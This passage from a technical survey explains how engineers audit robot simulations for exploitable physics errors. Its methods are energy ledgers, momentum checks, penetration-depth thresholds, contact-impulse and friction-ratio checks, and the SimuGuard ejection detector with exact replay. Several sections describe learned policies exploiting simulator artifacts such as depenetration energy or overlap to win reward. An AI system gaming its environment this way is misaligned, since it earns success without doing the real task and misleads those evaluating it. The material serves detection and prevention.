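| Wrong observations | 4 | Two numbers in the wrong order |

Without observation noise, the method identified exactly which relations each of the 15 faults had broken, and it raised no alarm on two fault-free simulations. In all seven cases where a constant was wrong, it also identified which one. With noise of 0.001, it still located 12 of the 15 faults. Directly comparing faulty and correct rollouts from the same starting states also detected all 15 faults but couldn't show which law had failed, so the main benefit of checking invariants was finding the cause.

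Eleven of the faults, all of those on Acrobot, affected energy. Wrong masses did so because the researchers calculated energy with the correct ones. If the ledger uses the simulator's own values, a wrong mass causes no residual, because the simulation conserves energy for a robot of that mass. An engineer should use the simulator's values to look for energy that the engine creates. Repeating the calculation with measured masses can then reveal errors in the robot file.

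The background error limits how small a fault the audit can find. Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael measured this limit on the released version of Acrobot by changing two of its constants by up to 30 percent.

| Time step | Energy drift in the correct simulation | Smallest error located in either constant |
|---|---|---|
| 200 ms (standard) | 0.36% | None |
| 50 ms | 0.0004% | 0.1%, the smallest tested |
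| 10 ms | 0.000002% | 0.1%, the smallest tested |

At Acrobot's standard time step, even a 30 percent error was too small to distinguish from the drift. A residual that shrinks with the time step suggests an integration error, while one that levels off suggests an error in the equations or the ledger. For example, a variant of Acrobot that omits one Coriolis term gained or lost about 0.017 percent of its energy however small the step became.

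Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael also compared 350 pairs of software releases across 11 standard simulations and found no changes in the dynamics. They found an inconsistency in Reacher, which reports joint angles from the end of a time step but takes the fingertip position from slightly earlier. The mismatch was only about 6 × 10⁻⁹ and harmless there, but a similar mistake could matter in a ledger for a fast robot. If the 12 kg robot rises at 2 m/s and its logged position is one 5 ms step old, the logged height is off by 10 mm and the calculated potential energy by 1.2 J.

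The study provides little evidence about contact, where many exploits arise. The researchers excluded walking robots because ground forces and damping break the exact relations the method relies on. They also planted the faults themselves, and no policy had learned to use them. The results show that energy checks can locate simulator errors in simple mechanisms, but not how many learned exploits the checks would catch.

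### Springy contacts and moving floors

A soft contact stores energy when something presses into it. If it behaves like a spring with a stiffness of 20,000 N/m, compressing it by 20 mm stores 4 J. A ledger without this term shows a loss of 4 J as the robot lands and a gain of up to 4 J as it takes off. A window that starts at maximum compression could therefore cause a false alarm.

The engineer can avoid this by keeping a running total for each contact, adding the work it absorbs and subtracting the work it returns. The total must never fall below zero. If a foot puts 4 J into the floor and gets 3 J back, nothing is wrong. If it puts in 0.5 J and gets 6 J back, the engine has supplied 5.5 J. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, a can gained 2.4 J while no part of the robot touched it. The engineer has to calculate the total using contact forces from the rollout itself because, as MuJoCo's documentation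 explains, motion alone doesn't reveal the force of a hard contact. For example, a robot can push on a wall gently or strongly without moving.

A physics engine can add energy directly when it pushes overlapping bodies apart. According to an answer on NVIDIA's developer forum, *How are penetration forces calculated in PhysX 4 and 5*, PhysX 4 corrects an overlap at 0.8 times the speed that would clear it in one step, and PhysX 5 varies this factor. With a 9 mm overlap and a 5 ms step, PhysX 4 would push the bodies apart at 1.44 m/s. A 0.5 kg foot that kept this speed would gain about 0.5 J, and a 12 kg robot moving as one piece would gain 12.4 J.

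Corrections can also remove energy when they oppose a body's motion. A policy could exploit this, for example by letting the engine stop a hard landing that the real legs couldn't absorb. Large negative residuals are therefore worth checking too, although they most often come from friction or damping that the engineer forgot to record.

Some simulation code changes positions without applying a force. In the humanoid arm study, the code returned the robot's base and its 36 other joints to fixed positions after every physics step, so the team could test the arm without a balance controller. An energy audit of the whole robot would show energy appearing and disappearing, even if the arm policy was sound. The engineer should either limit the audit to parts that the code doesn't reposition or log every such change and record the resulting energy separately.

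A moving floor is a legitimate source of energy. If the 12 kg robot stands still on a lift that rises 0.5 m, it gains 59 J while its motors do no work. The lift's contribution is the contact force multiplied by the velocity of the lift's surface, summed over the physics steps. Ready-made tools may classify this work differently. For example, according to Algoryx's *Energy calculations*, a guide to the energy records in the AGX Dynamics engine, the engine treats all external forces as dissipative, so the engineer would have to separate the lift's work from real losses.

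Including the lift's work makes the energy budget balance, but the simulated lift may still be unrealistic. Simulators often move platforms along a fixed path however hard the robot pushes on them. A policy could draw unlimited power from such a platform, so the engineer should compare the force and power the simulated platform supplies with what the real one can supply.

Losses elsewhere can also conceal a gain. Suppose a robot walks on level ground for 10 seconds at a steady speed. It gains 2 J from depenetration at each of its 20 footsteps, the motors supply 5 J, and damping removes 45 J, so its energy is the same at the start and end. Without a record of the damping, the ledger shows 5 J of motor work and no gain in energy, which looks like an ordinary loss. Shorter windows make the error visible because damping removes only about 0.02 J in 5 ms, far less than the 2 J gained at a footstep.

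### Energy measurements in published work

No published study appears to have used a complete energy ledger to find exploits in learned robot policies. Zhou and colleagues' detector includes a partial energy check. It compares an object's speed after a suspicious contact with the speed it could have gained by falling, and keeps the case only if the object moves more than 1.5 times as fast. Because kinetic energy depends on the square of speed, the object must have more than 2.25 times the energy gravity could have supplied. The detector doesn't calculate the robot's work on the object, and people review the cases it flags.

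In *Physics-Informed Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Ramesh and Ravindran (2022) used an earlier form of the residual to test learned models of seven simple mechanisms, from a pendulum to a cart with three poles. The mechanisms had no contact or friction, so the change in energy should have equaled the motors' work. They defined the energy error as the absolute difference between the two and averaged it over 10,000 short trajectories from each model. A neural network built around the equations of mechanics had a much lower error than a standard network on every mechanism.

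Lower energy error didn't always lead to a better policy. On three mechanisms that were not sensitive to small differences in their starting state, policies trained with either model solved the task and scored about the same. On three of the four sensitive mechanisms, only policies trained with the physics-based model succeeded. The measure was suitable for comparing models, but it would be less useful for finding exploits, because the absolute value treats energy gains and losses alike and averaging over thousands of trajectories could hide a large gain in a few. *PH-Dreamer* (2026), a more recent paper on learned models, compares predicted energy with MuJoCo's values on six tasks.

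Most other energy studies of policies measure how much energy a robot uses. In *Energy-Regularized Imitation Learning for Force- and Work-Aware Robotic Manipulation*, Otani, Taketsugu and Ukita (2026) calculated work from joint torques and movements on 12 simulated tasks. Their training method lowered average work from 208.8 to 204.4 J, while success rose from 86.2 to 86.9 percent. These figures don't show whether the motors' work accounted for all of the robot's energy.

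Measures of energy consumption are also calculated differently from the ledger. *PH-Dreamer* adds the absolute value of mechanical work to an estimate of motor heating. This total is sensible for comparing efficiency but would overstate the energy that entered the robot's motion. *When Is a Learned Command Adapter Worth It?* (2026), a study of walking policies, cautions that even absolute joint work differs from electrical energy.

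Still, studies like these already record joint torques and speeds. Also recording the robot's energy at the start and end of each rollout would give a lower bound on the residual, as long as nothing else pushes the system. Hardware measurements would help, but they can't replace the audit. In *Passivity-Centric Safe Reinforcement Learning for Contact-Rich Robotic Tasks* (2025), policies trained with tighter energy limits used less energy both in simulation and on a robot, but they used it at different rates in the two settings. The paper attributes this to modeling errors and real friction, so a difference in consumption alone doesn't indicate an exploit.

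### Exploits that leave the ledger balanced

An energy check can miss unrealistic contact forces, because a force does no work on something that doesn't move. A gripper that holds a box still with twice the real friction adds no energy, and neither does a wheelchair that stays fixed when the robot leans on it. The check can also miss unrealistically low friction. If the 12 kg robot slides one meter with a simulated friction coefficient of 0.1, it loses about 12 J and the log records 12 J, so the energy balances even if the real coefficient is 0.5 and the real loss would be 59 J.

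Energy has no direction, so an error in momentum can also go unnoticed. Suppose the 12 kg robot drifts to the left at 1 m/s during a jump and suddenly drifts to the right at the same speed. Its kinetic energy is 6 J before and after, but its momentum has changed by 24 kg m/s with nothing to push against. A separate check can compare the change in momentum $p$ with the forces that acted:

$$\Delta p = \sum_t h\,(m\mathbf{g} + f_t)$$

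where $\mathbf{g}$ is the acceleration due to gravity and $f_t$ is the total of all other external forces, including contact. In flight, with air resistance left out, the robot's horizontal momentum and its angular momentum about its center of mass should both stay constant. The robot may still turn its body by swinging its limbs, as a falling cat does, so a change of orientation is not an error in itself.

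The momentum check and the energy ledger are both necessary. When depenetration launches a robot off the floor, the logged contact force accounts for the change in momentum, so the momentum check passes. Only the energy ledger shows that the robot gained energy the floor could not have supplied.

Both balances can be correct even when the simulated motors do work that the real motors could not. If the simulated robot puts 59 J into its jump within 20 ms, its motors deliver an average of nearly 3 kW. The log includes all of that energy, so the residual is zero even if the real motors could supply only a tenth of that power.

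## Measuring how far solid bodies overlap

A simulated peg can sink into the wall of a hole and stay there without gaining energy, so an energy audit may not reveal the error. To catch it, the engineer has to measure how far bodies that should be solid overlap.

For a point $x$ and a body $B$, let $\phi_B(x)$ be the distance from $x$ to the nearest point on $B$'s surface, with a minus sign when $x$ is inside $B$. The penetration depth of body $A$ in body $B$ is then

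$$d(A,B)=\max_{x\in A}\,\max\big(0,\,-\phi_B(x)\big)$$

The penetration depth of body $A$ into body $B$ is how deep the deepest point of $A$ lies inside $B$. This depth can change if the bodies are swapped. If a needle 2 mm thick goes 10 mm into a large block, its tip is 10 mm deep in the block, but no point of the block is more than 1 mm inside the needle. A careful check computes the depth both ways and keeps the larger value.

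### Why some overlap is normal

In an engine with soft contacts, two bodies overlap in proportion to the load between them. A load of 40 N on a contact of stiffness 20,000 N/m gives an overlap of 2 mm.

When the load comes from a robot's foot on the floor, the robot stands 2 mm too low, which hardly affects how it walks. The same overlap matters a great deal for a peg in a hole with 0.5 mm of clearance on each side. A real peg can sit at most 0.5 mm off center, but a simulated peg pressing sideways with 40 N can overlap the wall by 2 mm and sit 2.5 mm off center. The policy's target therefore has roughly 25 times the area in simulation.

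In a survey of learning methods for robot hands, Abuelsamen traces overlap to three causes within a time step. Bodies keep approaching each other between collision checks, soft contacts give way under load, and the contact solver stops before finding the exact forces. An engineer can halve the time step, stiffen the contacts and tighten the solver in separate runs to see which change reduces the overlap most. Abuelsamen found no measurement of which cause dominates in a grasp.

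In MuJoCo, how far an object resting under its own weight sinks into the surface below doesn't depend on its mass. A gripper squeezing the object adds a load beyond the object's weight and can sink further into it. Overlap measured on resting objects is therefore a poor guide to overlap in a grasp.

### A threshold that follows the tolerance

Suppose a task tolerates a position error of $c$ in reality. With an overlap of $d$, the simulation tolerates an error of about $c+d$. To keep the simulated tolerance from exceeding the real one by more than a fraction $\alpha$, the engineer needs

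$$c+d \le (1+\alpha)\,c, \qquad\text{so}\qquad d \le \alpha c.$$

If the engineer accepts an excess of 20 percent, a clearance of 0.5 mm gives a threshold of 0.1 mm. To keep the overlap within this threshold under a 40 N load, the contact needs a stiffness of at least 400,000 N/m, which is 20 times the stiffness in the example above. With a 0.1 kg peg, the stability limit for spring-like contacts would then require time steps shorter than 1 ms.

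No single threshold suits every task. *InsertAnything* (Ma, Meng and colleagues, 2026) trained insertion policies on parts with four nominal clearances, from 2 mm down to 0.02 mm. The table shows the 20 percent rule applied to each clearance.

| Clearance | Threshold at 20 percent | 1 mm of overlap, as a multiple of the clearance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 mm | 0.4 mm | 0.5 |
| 0.5 mm | 0.1 mm | 2 |
| 0.1 mm | 0.02 mm | 10 |
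| 0.02 mm | 0.004 mm | 50 |

At the tightest clearance, the mesh itself may not be accurate enough. If a 16 mm round hole is modeled as a 64-sided polygon with its corners on the true circle, the sides cut into the hole by up to 0.01 mm, more than twice the threshold. The polygon would need about 100 sides to reduce this error to 0.004 mm.

A threshold can also be too strict. Abuelsamen proposes reporting how often a hand and an object overlap by more than 2 mm, but calls this limit a convention. Recorded human grasps in one dataset average 3.25 mm of overlap by a similar measurement, perhaps partly because real skin compresses and a mesh doesn't. If a rubber fingertip compresses by 2 mm under a 40 N load, an accurate simulation with rigid shapes should show about 2 mm of overlap under that load. For soft parts, the engineer should measure the real compression and flag only overlap beyond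 it.

### Contact lists and original meshes

The engineer can read the depth of overlap from the engine or calculate it separately. Many engines keep a list of current contacts with the depth at each one. Reading this list at every physics step takes little compute, and it gives the depth the engine uses to compute contact forces. But some toolkits don't provide the depth. According to Abuelsamen, Isaac Lab's contact sensor gives the force, the duration and an average contact point, but no depth.

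The engine measures overlap between its collision shapes, which are often simpler than the original meshes. MuJoCo's convex hulls, for example, fill in a hole in a plate unless the engineer builds the plate from several convex pieces or uses another collision method. *Blind Precise Assembly* (Bronars, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested three automatic methods on a 16 mm hole with clearances down to 0.02 mm. Two were programs that split the plate into convex pieces, and both left wall material inside the hole. The third, MuJoCo's signed-distance method, which finds contacts from distances to the surface, missed some contacts and rounded the rim.

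The team also dropped a perfectly centered peg from 1 mm above the plate. With each of the three methods at its default settings, the peg stopped on the rim or jammed. It fell cleanly through a hole they had built from exact convex pieces.

If a collision shape is larger than the real part, the engine can report overlap where the parts wouldn't touch. PhysX can also report false overlap because of the threshold in its collision code that caused the can ejections. If the shape is too small or too coarse, the engine can report no overlap where the original meshes intersect. Abuelsamen cites D-Grasp, a method for generating hand grasps. Its paper reports zero overlap in the simulator, which used simplified meshes, and nonzero overlap for one frame with the original meshes. The D-Grasp paper also warns that deep overlap can raise the success rate, because an object tangled in the hand's mesh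 can't fall out.

The engineer can check overlap independently by logging the position and orientation of every body, placing the original meshes there and calculating how deeply they overlap. This works with any engine, but it can miss overlap in several ways.

Thin walls limit the depth the check can measure. No point inside a 2 mm wall is more than 1 mm from its surface, so if the check samples points only on the peg, the measured depth never exceeds 1 mm, even when the peg goes straight through the wall. Sampling the wall as well solves this, because points on the wall can be up to 8 mm deep inside a 16 mm peg.

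Small overlaps can fall between the sample points. A peg 16 mm wide and 50 mm long has a surface of about 2,900 mm², so 1,000 random points average one per 2.9 mm². A 0.5 mm² overlap at an edge would contain no sample point about 84 percent of the time, so it helps to add extra points along the edges.

The log can also miss a brief overlap. If a 0.1 kg part hits an undamped contact of stiffness 20,000 N/m at 0.5 m/s, it sinks in by 1.1 mm and leaves after about 7 ms. A log with one frame every 20 ms would record any overlap in only about 35 percent of such impacts.

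Logging every physics step is better than logging only some of them, but it can still miss one body passing through another. A 2 mm bead moving at 1 m/s travels 5 mm in a 5 ms step, so it can pass through a 2 mm wall without overlapping it at either end of the step. The engineer can catch this by testing whether the bead's path between two steps crosses the wall.

### Penalizing overlap during training

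Tang, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *IndustReal*, used a geometric check while training a robot arm to insert pegs into holes with clearances of 0.5 to 0.6 mm. They simulated 120 physics steps per second. A peg moving at 0.1 m/s travels 0.8 mm in one step, so it can move further than the clearance before the next collision check.

Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Sample 1,000 points on or inside the peg's mesh.
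2. Move the points to the peg's current pose relative to the part with the hole.
3. Find the closest point on that part's mesh for each sample.
4. If the sample is inside the solid part, calculate its depth.
5. Return the largest depth.

The team compared four ways of using the result in training, all with the same underlying reward and the same gradual increase in difficulty.

| Training variant | Overlap below 1 mm | Overlap above 1 mm |
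|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Full reward | Full reward |
| Filter only | Full reward | Episode ignored |
| Weight only | Reduced reward | Reduced reward |
| Filter and weight | Reduced reward | Episode ignored |

The weight multiplies the total reward for an episode by $1-\tanh(d/\epsilon_d)$, where $d$ is the overlap depth and $\epsilon_d$ sets how quickly the reward falls as $d$ grows. If $\epsilon_d$ were 1 mm, an overlap of 0.1 mm would leave 90 percent of the reward, 0.5 mm would leave 54 percent, and 0.9 mm would leave 28 percent. The main text uses the maximum depth for $d$, but a table in the appendix calls it the mean. A mean would penalize a small, deep overlap much less than the maximum would.

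Tang and colleagues tested each variant in simulation with five random seeds and 1,000 trials per seed. They counted successes separately for episodes whose maximum overlap stayed below 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 mm, and also with no limit. The variant that combined filtering and weighting had success rates of 84.9 to 87.6 percent across these limits. None of the other three variants exceeded 40 percent under the 0.5 mm limit or with no limit.

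The baseline scored low even without a limit, so it hadn't found a reliable way to succeed by pushing through the wall. The experiment therefore shows that penalizing overlap helped the policy learn, but it doesn't show that the check can expose a high-scoring policy that relies on overlap. The combined variant's success rate varied by only 2.7 points across the limits, so few of its successes can have involved deep overlap.

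It isn't clear why the combination worked so much better than either part. Perhaps the filter alone left an overlap of 0.9 mm unpenalized, while the weight alone still let the policy learn from episodes with much deeper overlap.

The 1 mm filter was also loose for this task, at almost twice the clearance. Even the strictest test limit, 0.5 mm, could roughly double the position error that the peg tolerates. The 20 percent rule would give a limit of about 0.1 mm.

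Tang and colleagues describe running the check each episode. A check of only the final pose would miss a peg that had cut through the rim but ended up properly inside the hole. Abuelsamen reports that a task in NVIDIA's released code calculates the overlap depth at every step, which is safer for an audit.

On the real robot, the policy fully inserted the peg in 46 of 60 attempts. In most of the failures, the peg slipped in the gripper or wedged in the hole. The team reports no hardware trials of policies trained without the overlap penalty, so the results don't show how much the penalty helped transfer.

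Later projects have also used other methods. *AutoMate* (2024), which trained policies for many more part shapes, mainly reused *IndustReal*'s methods for transferring policies to hardware. Ma and colleagues multiply the reward for moving down by a factor that shrinks as the peg moves off center, and for pegs that aren't round, they give this reward only when the rotation is nearly right. Their reward has no overlap term, but this design probably makes forcing the peg through a wall less rewarding. One of their policies, trained only on a simulated hexagonal peg, succeeded in 95 percent of trials on eight unfamiliar real tasks.

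Bronars and colleagues made the simulated holes more accurate. Their policy inserted real pegs in 173 of 237 trials, or 73 percent, and in 66 percent of trials with a peg that had only 0.5 mm of clearance per side. These two projects show that policies can transfer without an explicit overlap penalty, but accurate contact simulation may not be the reason, because both policies could also sense and correct for contact, one through fingertip forces and the other through the motion of the robot's joints.

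### Why published depths are hard to compare

Researchers rarely report how far bodies overlap in their simulations. Abuelsamen examined 15 simulators and 113 papers on learned control of robot hands. Only two of the simulators' own papers report a penetration depth, and both are about contact accuracy. None of the 113 papers reports how far the hand sank into the object in the simulated physics that the paper's own policy ran in.

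To test this finding, Abuelsamen reread a random sample of 25 of the 85 papers that the survey had classed as not addressing penetration. None contained such a measurement. With a sample of this size, up to 8 of the 85 papers could still be exceptions, at 95 percent confidence. *IndustReal* doesn't contradict the finding, because it used a gripper rather than a multi-fingered hand.

The depths that do appear in engine papers describe very different situations. In the Dojo paper, a humanoid dropped onto the floor in MuJoCo overlaps it by tens of millimeters. Drake's much smaller figures are calculated limits for a point mass at rest. Neither describes a fingertip pressing on an object, so a smaller number doesn't mean an engine is better for grasping.

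*ComFree-Sim*, from March 2026, directly compares two engines in the same scene. A stack of 125 cubes, spheres and other simple shapes, each about 5 cm across, fell onto a flat box. Both engines used the same collision detection and integration method, with 2 ms steps. The test recorded the overlap at every contact for 1,000 steps.

| Engine | Stiffness setting | Damping setting | Depth in mm (mean ± standard deviation) |
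|---|---|---|---|
| MuJoCo Warp | – | – | 1.7 ± 4.9 |
| ComFree-Sim | 0.1 | 0.001 | 3.9 ± 6.9 |
| ComFree-Sim | 0.3 | 0.001 | 1.6 ± 3.3 |
| ComFree-Sim | 0.5 | 0.001 | 1.0 ± 2.1 |
| ComFree-Sim | 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.9 ± 1.5 |

The paper's text says that penetration increases with the stiffness setting, but its figures show the opposite. Varying two user settings changed ComFree-Sim's average penetration depth by a factor of more than four, enough to put it above or below MuJoCo Warp's. The test doesn't establish which engine allows less penetration, because it varied the contact settings in only one of them.

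The averages also don't show the deepest contacts, which might be the only ones an exploit uses. Depth can't be negative, so a standard deviation of 4.9 mm around a mean of 1.7 mm means that some contacts were far deeper than average. For example, the mean and standard deviation would be about the same if 11 percent of contacts overlapped by 16 mm and the rest didn't overlap at all.

Abuelsamen therefore proposes running 100 simulated rollouts and reporting the maximum depth in each, along with the mean and the share of frames above the threshold. The code that measures depth should not be used in training, because a policy might then learn to make bodies overlap where the measurement has no sample points. Nobody has yet tried the full protocol.

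### From overlap to exploit, and exploits without overlap

A depth above the threshold doesn't prove that a policy relies on the overlap. For example, some objects start out overlapping their support before the policy acts. The engineer can test a suspicious case by stiffening the contacts and running the policy again, with shorter time steps if the stiffer contacts require them. In the peg example, making the contact ten times as stiff reduces the overlap from 2 mm to 0.2 mm. If the policy still succeeds as often, it didn't rely on the overlap. If the peg now usually stops at the rim, most of the earlier successes probably depended on the overlap.

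Many exploits involve no unusual overlap. Sims's swimmers gained energy without touching anything solid, and a robot with an impossibly strong motor can jump from normal contact with the floor.

Some contact errors leave a gap between the bodies. For example, if the engine fills in the opening of a mug's handle, a policy can lift the mug by pressing a finger against the filled opening. The collision shapes touch normally, but the original meshes are several millimeters apart. A sliding foot in MuJoCo can also receive a force from a floor it isn't touching.

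An engineer can detect contact forces that act across a gap by recording the signed distance $\phi$, without replacing positive values with zero, and comparing it with the contact force. A force of 10 N across a 6 mm gap is as suspicious as a 6 mm overlap. This check does not detect excessive friction, because the surfaces touch normally and only the force between them is wrong.

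## Contact forces, sudden ejections and impossible grips

When two surfaces touch normally and only the force between them is wrong, the engineer has to examine the force itself. The impulse of a force is its total over time,

$$I=\int F\,dt,$$

measured in newton-seconds (N·s). It equals the change in momentum that the force causes. Stopping a 1.5 kg foot that lands at 2 m/s takes an impulse of 3 N·s on any floor, whether concrete or foam.

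### Why a force peak misleads

An engine with hard contacts stops the foot within one time step. It calculates an impulse, and the force depends on how long the step is. NVIDIA's *PxContactPairPoint*, the reference page for PhysX's contact records, lists an impulse for each contact point and tells users to divide it by the time step to get a force. For the same landing, this gives:

| Time step | Force from an impulse of 3 N·s |
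|---|---|
| 4 ms | 750 N |
| 2 ms | 1,500 N |
| 1 ms | 3,000 N |

This landing would trigger a 1,000 N alarm at 1 ms but not at 4 ms. If a real rubber sole takes 10 ms to stop, the average force is 300 N and the peak is probably around 470 N.

In an engine with soft contacts, the peak force depends on the stiffness setting. An undamped contact with a stiffness of 20,000 N/m would stop the foot with a peak force of about 350 N. At 400,000 N/m, the stiffness that the tight peg-in-hole task needed, the peak would be about 1,550 N.

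The integration method can also create force peaks. In one *GS-Playground* test, a simulated gripper lifts a rigid cube and holds it still, so the vertical friction force should equal the cube's weight. The force stayed close to that value with MuJoCo's fast implicit integrator but oscillated widely around it with the Euler integrator, so the highest force logged in the Euler run is little use for judging the grip.

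### Impulse over a fixed window

Adding up the impulses over a fixed time removes most of the dependence on step size. For a window of length $W$, the average force is

$$\bar F_W=\frac{1}{W}\sum_{t\in W} I_t .$$

With a 20 ms window, the landing gives 150 N at every step size in the table. The window has to be a fixed number of milliseconds, because with a fixed number of steps the force would again depend on the step size.

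A 12 kg robot standing still receives an impulse of 2.4 N·s from the floor every 20 ms, so the engineer should subtract this usual impulse before looking for a sudden contact.

The engineer should add the impulses between each pair of bodies as vectors, because a single contact point can be misleading. Zhou and colleagues recorded a case in which a 60 g tube left a rack at 4.3 m/s. One contact point had an impulse of 1.08 N·s, enough by itself to accelerate the tube to 18 m/s. The tube's momentum changed by only about 0.26 N·s, so other contacts presumably canceled most of that impulse. Impulses from different pairs should stay separate, because adding them can hide an impossible grip. Two fingers that squeeze a box with 500 N from opposite sides apply no net force to it, but no ordinary gripper could press that hard.

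Momentum also limits the impulse a passive contact can deliver. If the foot bounces back at its landing speed, the impulse is 6 N·s. Any impulse beyond that has to come from the robot's weight, its motors or energy stored earlier.

### The robot's rated load and the object's mass

Engineers can then compare the averaged force with the rated load, the largest force the manufacturer allows on a part. Suppose a robot's wrist is rated for 100 N. An impulse of 0.3 N·s appears as 300 N over a 1 ms step but averages 15 N over 20 ms, so the wrist would probably survive it. An average of 150 N for half a second would overload the wrist. That is a good reason to stop the trial, but it doesn't prove an exploit, because the policy might succeed on hardware until the wrist breaks.

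Rated loads don't help much with light objects. One of the cans that Zhou and colleagues studied weighed 10 g and went from 0.2 to 22 m/s in a single 4 ms step. That takes an impulse of only 0.22 N·s, or an average force of 55 N over the step. Many grippers can press harder than that, so an alarm based on the robot's rating would miss the ejection. But 55 N is about 550 times the can's weight. Dividing the impulse by the object's mass gives its change in velocity, which is a better measure for anything the robot handles.

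### Sideways force and plausible friction

To check for excessive grip, the engineer divides the sideways force at a contact by the normal force, which is the part perpendicular to the surface:

$$\rho=\frac{\|f_T\|}{f_N}.$$

If $\rho$ is higher than the friction coefficient of the real materials, the real contact would slip. A tilt test can measure that coefficient.

For the 1 kg box that two fingers squeeze with 6 N each, $\rho$ is 9.8/12, or 0.82. With a real friction coefficient of 0.5, each finger would have to press with at least 9.8 N to hold the box.

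The limit should come from a measurement, not from the simulation file. An engine that enforces Coulomb's law keeps $\rho$ at or below its own coefficient, so comparing $\rho$ with that coefficient would pass every grip except those caused by solver errors, such as the extra grip along the diagonal of a friction pyramid.

The ratio of torque to normal force provides a similar check for twisting. MuJoCo contacts can include torsional friction, which resists rotation about the contact normal. Its coefficient is a length, interpreted in the engine's documentation as the diameter of the contact patch. If a fingertip presses with 12 N and resists a torque of 0.12 N·m, the ratio is 10 mm. A hard fingertip with a 2 mm contact patch could not resist that much torque at that force.

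*GS-Playground* describes a test of whether the engine itself grips too well. After the gripper has settled, the test measures the total normal force $N$ and calculates the lowest coefficient that can support the object:

$$\mu_{\text{crit}}=\frac{mg}{N}.$$

It then freezes the gripper's command, sets friction to a multiple of $\mu_{\text{crit}}$ and checks for slip over 5 seconds. For the 1 kg box, $\mu_{\text{crit}}$ is 0.82, so the box should slide at a coefficient of 0.74 and stay in place at 0.90. If it stays in place at 0.74, the simulated contact supports more load than Coulomb's law allows.

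The friction ratio needs data that simulators may not record by default. Isaac Lab's *Source code for isaaclab.sensors.contact_sensor.contact_sensor_data* defines the contact sensor's standard reading as the sum of the normal forces. The sensor reports friction forces only if the user switches them on and names the bodies to measure against, and the engineer still has to calculate the ratio. Treating the standard reading as the total force would also distort the momentum check, because a robot braking on level ground would seem to slow down without any horizontal force.

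The check can raise false alarms at light contacts. A finger that brushes a box with 0.010 N of normal force and 0.009 N of friction produces a ratio of 0.9, but the contact carries almost no load. The engineer can ignore contacts that carry less than, say, 5 percent of the object's weight, and can sum both forces over a time window to smooth out oscillations. Suction grippers need separate treatment because, if the log combines the pull of the suction and the push of the surface into one net force, the normal force can be close to zero while the cup holds firmly.

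### How SimuGuard finds an ejection

Unlike excessive friction, which can last for a whole rollout, an ejection can begin and end within one time step, between two frames of video. Zhou and colleagues built SimuGuard to find ejections in benchmarks, which are standard sets of simulated tasks for comparing policies. It attaches to the evaluation programs of RoboTwin, RoboDojo and RoboLab, which run on PhysX, and to those of LIBERO and RoboCasa, which run on MuJoCo.

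Before each physics step, SimuGuard records the commands and forces that drive the robot. After the step, it records the position and velocity of every body, along with the impulse and overlap depth for each pair in contact. In one check, recording did not change the trajectories of 59 objects, but it made LIBERO run 23 percent longer.

SimuGuard then looks for motion that starts at a contact and removes cases with an ordinary explanation.

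| Stage | What it keeps |
|---|---|
| Ejection | An object whose velocity jumps by 0.35 m/s or more within a single 4 ms step, at a speed above 0.5 m/s and no more than 40 ms after a contact. In the next 240 ms, it must also cover 4 cm and either spend 16 ms in free flight or keep colliding violently with its container. |
| Gravity | Objects whose peak speed in the next 0.1 s is more than 1.5 times what their fall could have produced |
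| Carrier | Objects that move at least 1.5 times as fast as any body that was passing the robot's motion on to them |

A change of 0.35 m/s in 4 ms is an acceleration of nearly nine times gravity. Dropped objects can easily exceed this when they land, so the gravity stage matters. An object that falls 5 cm reaches 1 m/s, and the stage removes it unless it moves faster than 1.5 m/s. The carrier stage covers cases like a robot shoving a basket of bread across the floor, where the bread moves quickly but no faster than the basket.

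In 200 rollouts of eight RoboTwin tasks, the first stage flagged 169 events. The gravity stage left 22 and the carrier stage 17.

Because these stages ignore the robot's work on the object, a policy that strikes objects on purpose could cause false alarms. Human reviewers found a real artifact in fewer than a third of the flagged rollouts they checked on RoboLab and RoboDojo, so a flag is only a reason to review the rollout. When each method flagged 15.9 percent of RoboLab's rollouts, SimuGuard found an estimated 84 percent of the rollouts with artifacts, compared with 65 percent for a simple limit on top speed and 34 percent for a simple limit on overlap depth.

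### Replaying the same rollout exactly

To find out whether an ejection decided the outcome, Zhou and colleagues needed to repeat the rollout with only the ejection removed. SimuGuard rebuilds the starting scene and applies the recorded robot commands from the first step, which reproduces the recorded motion to the last digit.

Replaying a rollout exactly took more than saving the commands. Some benchmark programs change the simulation between physics steps. LIBERO's software, for example, resets the values from which the contact solver starts its search. All 400 LIBERO replays with those values restored were exact, compared with none of the 33 without them. The success check can also depend on values outside the physics, such as how far the robot was told to open its gripper, which RoboTwin's checks use. When replays of 12 failed rollouts left this value out, only 7 had the same outcome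 as before.

SimuGuard can then change one setting 0.1 seconds before the first artifact, which keeps the earlier part of the rollout identical. The table shows results for the task of placing a can in a basket. The policy, LingBot-VA, had failed in 21 rollouts with an artifact and succeeded in 16 others. The speeds are medians over all 37 rollouts.

| Change | Failures that became successes | Peak speed of the can |
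|---|---|---|
| Depenetration limited to 1 m/s | 18 of 21 | 1.4 m/s |
| Can ten times heavier | 14 of 21 | 3.7 m/s |
| More solver iterations | 12 of 21 | 11.2 m/s |

More solver iterations turned more than half of the failures into successes, even though the can still flew off at 11 m/s. A can that leaves in a slightly different direction may land back in the basket. The number of failures that became successes is therefore weak evidence about the cause, and the can's speed is better evidence.

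Chance matters even more in closed-loop replay. When Zhou and colleagues let LingBot-VA take control one second before the artifact, with the physics unchanged, it succeeded in 10 of the 21 cases. The policy chooses its actions partly at random, and new choices often avoided the ejection.

As a control, the team briefly applied the depenetration limit to one object in 133 artifact-free rollouts. None of the outcomes changed, which makes it much more likely that the limit rescued the other rollouts by removing the ejection.

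### From 0.2 to 22 m/s in one step

The can that reached 22 m/s was resting in the basket, and the robot was not touching it. PhysX builds complicated shapes from convex pieces. One step before the ejection, the nearest relevant pieces of the can and the basket wall were 21 mm apart. In the next step, PhysX reported an overlap of 27.5 mm between them. In ejections like this one, the can moved less than 1 mm during the step, so it could not have entered the wall.

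According to NVIDIA's *Advanced Collision Detection*, PhysX generates contact points before two shapes touch, once the distance between them is less than the sum of their contact offsets. This lets the force build up smoothly as the shapes come together. RoboTwin's simulator gives each shape an offset of 10 mm, so it starts checking for contact between pieces of the can and the wall when they come within 20 mm.

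To measure the distance, PhysX uses an algorithm called GJK, which searches for the closest points by building small triangles from the corners of the two shapes. If a triangle is so thin that its area is practically zero, the algorithm drops one corner and continues with a line. PhysX 5.3.1 did this for a triangle with corners $a$, $b$ and $c$ when

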